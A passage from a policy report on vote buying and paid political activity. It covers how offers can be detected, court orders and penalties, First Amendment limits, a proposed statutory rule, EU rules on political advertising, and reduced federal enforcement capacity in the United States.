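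Archiving misses offers sent by text or made through a chatbot. An office can find some of these by having staff pose as voters, and AI agents are easy to test this way because they answer everyone. Staff could reply to a campaign's texts from a few dozen phones, ask how to get paid, and save the answers. They would have to ask neutral questions, because a persistent tester can lead a chatbot to make an offer that no ordinary voter would get.

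Payment records show who received money and how much, which let the Moldovan police count 138,000 accounts, but they seldom show why the money was sent. A $25 transfer for a vote looks the same as $25 for canvassing or for half a dinner bill. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 of a payment app's five million users in a state have sold a vote, and that a filter finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 sellers and about 25,000 innocent people. Looking for payers works better because few accounts send the same sum to 2,000 strangers in October, and an investigator can ask the account's owner for an explanation before looking at any recipient.

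Newsrooms could check public marketplace listings for paid campaigns every morning. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded RentAHuman's listings without logging in. The median listing had 695 views and 29 applications, so someone would probably soon notice an open offer to buy petition signatures. A poster who describes the job as market research, or who messages workers directly, would probably avoid detection. Keyword screens like the one Mehta and Deshkumar tested would also need rules about elections.

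Social media companies can look for accounts that post the same thing at the same time. This catches bots and careless organizers, such as the curators in Moldova who required misspelled hashtags. It mostly misses people like Marçal's clippers, who chose their own clips and posted from their own accounts. The companies also don't always act on what they can see. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by platforms to deal with political ads and coordinated fake activity before Hungary's election in April 2026.

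Participants can reveal private offers. Those who feel cheated talk most, and their lawsuits over America PAC's payments produced sworn testimony about how the scheme worked. Satisfied participants keep quiet, partly because federal law also punishes people who accept the money. A legislature could grant immunity to recipients of small sums who report an offer and hand over the payment. Some people would invent offers, so investigators should ask to see the phone that received the offer rather than rely on a screenshot.

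Undercover reporting is the best way to learn what organizers intend, because they explain their aims to recruits. It is slow, and Ziarul de Gardă's reporters needed four months in Shor's network. It also shows only the part of a scheme that the reporter reached. An employee recorded on a hidden camera may misunderstand his own program, which is how Texas Majority PAC explained Sky McAdams's remarks.

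| Evidence | Who holds it | Privacy cost | How it could implicate the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public offers | Anyone who saves a copy | Almost none | A clumsy post reads like a bribe |
| Payment records | Banks, payment apps, the campaign | High, since they expose unrelated spending | Wages look like bribes |
| Marketplace listings | The marketplace, though many are public | Low | Ordinary campaign jobs look suspicious |
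| Coordinated posting | Social media companies | High, since someone has to monitor political speech | Volunteers share a script |
| Participants' accounts | The participants | Low, since they choose what to share | Faked or cropped screenshots |
| Undercover reporting | The news outlet | Reporters deceive and record people | Selective editing, or one person's mistake |

Searching bank and platform records is more intrusive than the other methods, and it also produces the most false leads when investigators use it to look for suspects. It makes sense to start with public offers, listings and witnesses, and to ask a judge for the records only after one of those has pointed to a particular payer.

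### Stopping an offer before people vote

Of the penalties and orders covered here, only an emergency court order can take effect against a payer in the last week of a campaign. The legal basis is usually state law, such as Wisconsin's rule letting the attorney general sue over an impending violation or Pennsylvania's treatment of unlicensed lotteries as a nuisance. Courts can act within days, but three Wisconsin courts turned down Attorney General Josh Kaul without considering whether Musk's offer was legal.

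A legislature could prevent a repeat by requiring courts to presume irreparable harm whenever someone offers voters money shortly before an election. It could also send all such cases to one court and require a hearing within 48 hours. The main objection is that a judge with little evidence might shut down a lawful campaign, and winning an appeal after the election would not help it. A narrower order would freeze only the payments until a full hearing and leave the petition, the ads and the rally alone. Since some voters would already have acted on the offer, the judge should also make the payer announce the freeze wherever it advertised the money.

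### Charges and lawsuits afterward

Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the two federal statutes and state bribery laws. These cases are slow, and federal prosecutors usually have five years to file charges. The threat of prison also makes criminal charges poorly suited to small payments and badly worded posts. When California's legislature considered its ban on paying people to vote or register, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office opposed creating another felony in a country that already imprisons so many people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Elections, the office preferred campaign finance reform and more transparency.

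Civil fines that grew with the size of the scheme would suit most of these cases better. The maximum fine under the main federal statute is $10,000. If a court had found America PAC's 18 prizes in 2024 illegal, a fine of twice the money offered would have been $36 million. For the man who paid two undercover officers $5 each, it would have been $20.

Participants who did not get what a payer promised can sue for breach of contract or consumer fraud. The suits over the 2024 giveaway took almost two years to settle. A more serious problem is that these suits enforce the payer's promise but do not protect the election, so they pose no risk to a payer who buys signatures or votes and pays promptly.

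States could instead let opposing candidates sue, as the rival party PSB did in Brazil. Candidates have a strong incentive to look for evidence, and a losing candidate has an obvious injury, unlike the voters who sued Musk in Wisconsin. Candidates might also file baseless suits in the final week of a campaign, so judges should be able to make those who do pay the other side's legal costs.

### What the First Amendment protects

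In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Colorado law that made it a felony to pay people to circulate petitions for ballot initiatives. Supporters of a measure to deregulate trucking, who had six months to collect about 47,000 signatures, had challenged the law. The Court called a circulator's conversation with a voter "core political speech" and found that banning payment left fewer people to carry the message and made it harder to get the measure on the ballot.

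Colorado argued that its ban on paying petition canvassers prevented fraud. The Court answered that other state laws already dealt with fraud, including one against paying people to *sign*. Nobody had challenged that law, so the Court did not rule on it, but the justices seem to have considered it unobjectionable. States can therefore be fairly confident that they may ban paying people to sign official petitions, but a ban on paying canvassers to collect signatures is unconstitutional.

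*Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999) dealt with milder rules, also from Colorado. The Court struck down requirements that circulators be registered voters and wear name badges, and that sponsors report each paid circulator's name and earnings. The state could still make sponsors disclose their names and total spending. A law that made a campaign publish the name of everyone it paid to recruit friends would run into the same problem, but a law that required only totals would not.

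Neither case settles how states may regulate pay per signature. PBS reports that some states ban it, and the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 529* (2025), which passed the state Senate in November 2025, would ban it in Michigan. Federal appeals courts upheld such bans in North Dakota and Oregon. Another appeals court, whose rulings bind Michigan's federal courts, struck down Ohio's ban, which allowed circulators to be paid only for their time. Michigan's bill prohibits only a fixed rate per signature or sheet, so it may survive a similar challenge. These measures regulate how circulators are paid and don't address the people who sign.

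Unlike Colorado's petitions, America PAC's had no legal effect. A state can defend a ban on buying ballot-initiative signatures as protecting the ballot, but signing a statement of opinion puts nothing on the ballot, so the state would need another interest to justify a ban on paying for those signatures.

A Wisconsin bill from April 2025 shows how hard it is to write a narrow ban on paying people to sign petitions. Democratic legislators proposed making it a felony to offer anyone more than $5 in value to sign, or not to sign, a petition on a candidate, a referendum, legislation or a political or social issue. According to Wisconsin Watch (2025), the ban would apply to petitions directly related to an election and to any that circulated during an "election period." One period ran from December 1 to the spring election and the other from April 15 to the general election. In a year with both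 elections, the two periods cover all but about five weeks. Under the bill, an environmental group that gave a $10 tote bag to people who signed its climate petition in July of such a year would have committed a felony.

No Republican had signed on when the sponsors introduced the bill, and it failed in March 2026 without a recorded vote, according to PRIA's *WI AB227* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site. The bill may have helped Musk, because its sponsors wrote to their colleagues that paying people to sign a petition was "not explicitly banned by current law," which his lawyers would want to show.

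### Banning the eligibility condition

A narrower law could allow payments for signatures but prohibit limiting them to registered voters. California's new ban does this by covering every payment that depends on registration status. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 79–0 in the final votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB398* (2025).

The California wording covers too much. The Assembly committee's staff noticed that members of the state's redistricting commission are paid and must be registered voters with a voting record, and that candidates for some paid offices must be registered. The legislature then exempted payments from government. The staff warned that other unintended consequences might remain, and at least one seems to. If a polling firm pays only registered voters to join a focus group, the payment depends on registration status, and no exemption covers it.

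A better rule might read:

> No private person or group may offer or give a reward for an act other than voting or registering to vote if someone could become eligible for the reward by voting in the current election or by registering after the offer was announced.

The test is whether someone could qualify for the payment by registering to vote. Paid focus groups pass if the firm recruits people who were already registered. America PAC's $100 payment for signing its petition fails because a Pennsylvanian could register that week and collect the money. It would have passed if the PAC had required signers to have registered before a cutoff date.

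Paid canvassers are a harder case. The proposed rule allows ordinary canvassing wages, unless the campaign hires only registered voters and lets people register to get the job. But committees that back ballot initiatives often pay circulators for each *valid* signature, and a signature is valid only if the signer is registered, so the circulator's pay depends on other people's registration. The rule allows this because it considers only how the person receiving the money qualifies for it. Extending it to the people she recruits would ban a common way of paying circulators and invite a challenge under *Meyer*. Without that extension, a campaign could still pay someone for each registered friend who signs, but federal law already makes it a crime for her to share the money with a friend in return for registering.

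Suppose a nonpartisan civic group raffles a bicycle at a candidate forum. The raffle passes if everyone who attends can enter. It fails if only registered voters can enter and the group has a registration table by the door, but the group can fix this by letting everyone in. A raffle for anyone who checks their registration online also passes, since people who turn out not to be registered still get a ticket. But the next page is usually a registration form, so this raffle comes close to paying people to register, and its legality would depend on the federal purpose test.

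The rule's main advantage is speed, because a judge could apply it by reading the terms of the offer, without deciding what the payer intended. The main objection, a fair one, is that it would change little, since America PAC would have lost few of its signers under a cutoff date. But the rule would remove the part of the scheme that gave people a financial reason to register.

### The case for leaving turnout payments alone

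The proposed rule deliberately excludes payments for voting itself. Federal law already forbids them when a federal office is on the ballot, and there are good reasons not to extend the ban to all other elections, such as school board races. A payment open to supporters of all candidates does not let the payer buy policy, and the little evidence available suggests that it raises turnout without making voters careless.

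Broad bans also cover trivial gifts. The California committee cited a dozen donuts and a chicken dinner as examples of what state law had allowed in a purely local election. Offering either to get people to vote in a school board election is now a crime there, with a maximum sentence of three years. The new law also makes it risky to repeat the two California experiments that produced much of the evidence on paying voters, though a researcher at a public university might argue that the exemption for government payments applies.

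The best argument on the other side is that a group can tell only its own supporters about a neutral offer. A state could answer this by allowing turnout rewards only if the payer announces them publicly and pays every voter in the district who claims one. In the invented town described earlier, paying only infrequent voters cost $60 per additional vote and paying everyone cost $287, so this rule would remove most of what payers gain by choosing whom to pay. It wouldn't stop a group from advertising the offer more heavily in friendly neighborhoods. A lottery would also stay cheap however many people entered, so the state might cap the prize too.

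### Labels on paid posts

Disclosure is the usual remedy for payments for acts that the law allows. It can work before the election, because viewers see the disclosure with the post. But the FEC decided in 2023 not to require influencers to tell their followers when a campaign is paying them, and in 2024 it declined to write special rules for AI-generated content.

Congress or a state could require paid political posts to carry a label naming the payer. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation*, the Supreme Court objected to making petition circulators wear badges that identified them, but left open whether a state could make them disclose that they were paid and by whom. Courts have long accepted such notices on political ads. A label that reads "paid for by America PAC", without the poster's legal name, would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Enforcing the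 rule against thousands of people who earn $5 a post would be much harder, so the law should make the campaign responsible for the labels and fine it for violations.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect on October 10, 2025, covers paid-for messages by or for a political actor and messages designed to influence an election. It applies to ads shown in the EU wherever the sponsor is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In the three months before an election, it bars firms from selling political ads to sponsors from outside the EU.

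The European Commission's non-binding guidance treats content creators as affected by the rules, PPC Land reported. According to Digital Policy Alert (2025), the guidance does not treat platforms as publishers of political ads when users upload the content themselves. That leaves the sponsor and the influencer mostly responsible for labeling a paid post. A contest like Marçal's would be a difficult case, because most clippers never earn anything and it is doubtful that an unpaid clip made in the hope of a prize is a paid-for message.

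Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue ads there on October 6, 2025, and its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to the regulation's "unworkable requirements." People can still post about politics without buying ads, so campaigns can still pay them to post.

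This worries Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads. Its *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) reports that German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on the platforms' ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of that, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Ads with a known sponsor have since disappeared, while political influencers still reach millions. The group thinks this probably helped the AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt state election, but spending figures can't show that, since the AfD had done well for years without buying many ads.

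Europe is still building the system. A pilot repository opened on October 12, 2026, to hold notices showing who sponsored each online ad, what it cost and whether the money came from outside the EU. For now its use is voluntary, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). In November the EU's democracy commissioner, Michael McGrath, met with interested groups to discuss how to make the rules clearer and easier to follow. The lesson for the United States is to start by requiring campaigns to label what they pay for, because a law that puts heavy duties on platforms may shift money from publicly visible ads to hidden payments.

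### Marketplaces, payment firms and toolmakers

States could require marketplaces to verify who is paying for any job connected with an election, keep the records for five years and release them under a court order. This would help workers who don't know whom they are working for and investigators trying to find out whether the payer is foreign. States could not easily make marketplaces liable for the listings themselves, because Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from most state liability for what users post, though not from federal criminal law.

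Payment apps in the United States already have to report suspicious transactions that add up to $2,000 or more. The Treasury could tell them what an election payment scheme looks like, such as one new account sending identical sums to hundreds of people in the weeks before a vote. Reports would take weeks to reach investigators at best. Nervous companies might also close the accounts of small political groups that pay canvassers by app, so the guidance should ask companies to report suspicious payments rather than block them.

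Determined payers can also move to services abroad. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research on online drug markets, which reliably reappeared after police shut them down.

The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) recommends holding developers liable if they know their software is designed to produce false claims about when and how to vote, even if they don't know about each claim. A legislature could apply the same standard to bots designed to offer money for votes, and prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had read a particular message. This would cover a chatbot like Shor's, which advertised a bonus for delivering a polling station, but not a campaign whose ordinary texting agent makes an illegal offer by mistake.

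In that campaign's case, it would be more useful to require that the agent's instructions and messages be kept until the time limit for charges runs out. This would let a court see what the campaign asked for and how many voters got a bad offer. It would also mean storing thousands of voters' private political conversations for years, so the law should let only a judge open them.

### Barring candidates

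Brazil's eight-year ban on Marçal is the heaviest penalty in any of these cases. American states could adopt a similar ban for state and local offices, and Kentucky's old statute did part of this by voiding a winner's election. States could not adopt one for Congress, because the Supreme Court has held that neither Congress nor the states can add to the Constitution's qualifications for federal legislators, which do not include a clean campaign record.

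Disqualification is also slow if courts allow proper appeals, and it would not affect the donors and outside groups behind most of the American schemes. A state could instead bar a repeat offender from funding campaigns for some years, but courts would probably treat that as a restriction on political speech.

### Who is left to enforce the rules

The Justice Department's Election Crimes Branch advises prosecutors on vote buying and other offenses. Its last head resigned after the department dropped corruption charges against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, and the department had not named a successor by June 2026. The branch is part of the Public Integrity Section, which shrank from 36 lawyers to two in the first eight months of Trump's second term, according to the news outlet NOTUS.

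The department also canceled training on election crimes for prosecutors and FBI agents. Pagliery (2026), in *2026 midterms poised to have less federal oversight*, reported that the department had taken down *Federal Prosecution of Election Offenses*, the manual that explains how it interprets the vote-buying statutes. According to a letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), the manual had been easy to find on the department's website under presidents of both parties. The statutes have not changed, but a campaign lawyer who wants to know how the department interprets them now has to find an old copy of the manual and guess whether it still applies.

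Local U.S. attorneys can still bring cases, and the department told Pagliery that it had named an election officer in every district. But since June 2025, these prosecutors have not had to consult the Public Integrity Section first. Former officials told NOTUS of more than a dozen investigations, involving politicians of both parties, in which the section's lawyers had rejected charges or pushed for narrower ones. Losing that check makes neglect more likely and makes it easier to bring a weak case against a political opponent. The section used to screen cases like the reported investigation of Texas Majority PAC, which a Republican congressman had asked for.

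The FEC has had no quorum since the spring of 2025. It needs four commissioners to write rules, issue advisory opinions or penalize anyone, and it has had only two since October of that year. Garrett (2025), in a report for Congress, notes that campaign finance law stays in force during such a gap and that the commission can enforce it later. Later enforcement may come too late, however. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 cases are waiting and about a third are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. During the whole midterm campaign, a committee could not get an advisory opinion on whether the 2024 canvassing opinion covered its paid relational program.

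The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026, on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and Greenwood expected it to confirm them. They would join two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. Broussard had written in April that the commission should have six members but that four would be acceptable.

The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, so with four members, any one commissioner could block a case. The commission also lost an estimated 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its financial report. A complaint about a payment scheme in the 2026 midterms would wait behind about a hundred cases that the commission must soon decide or drop.
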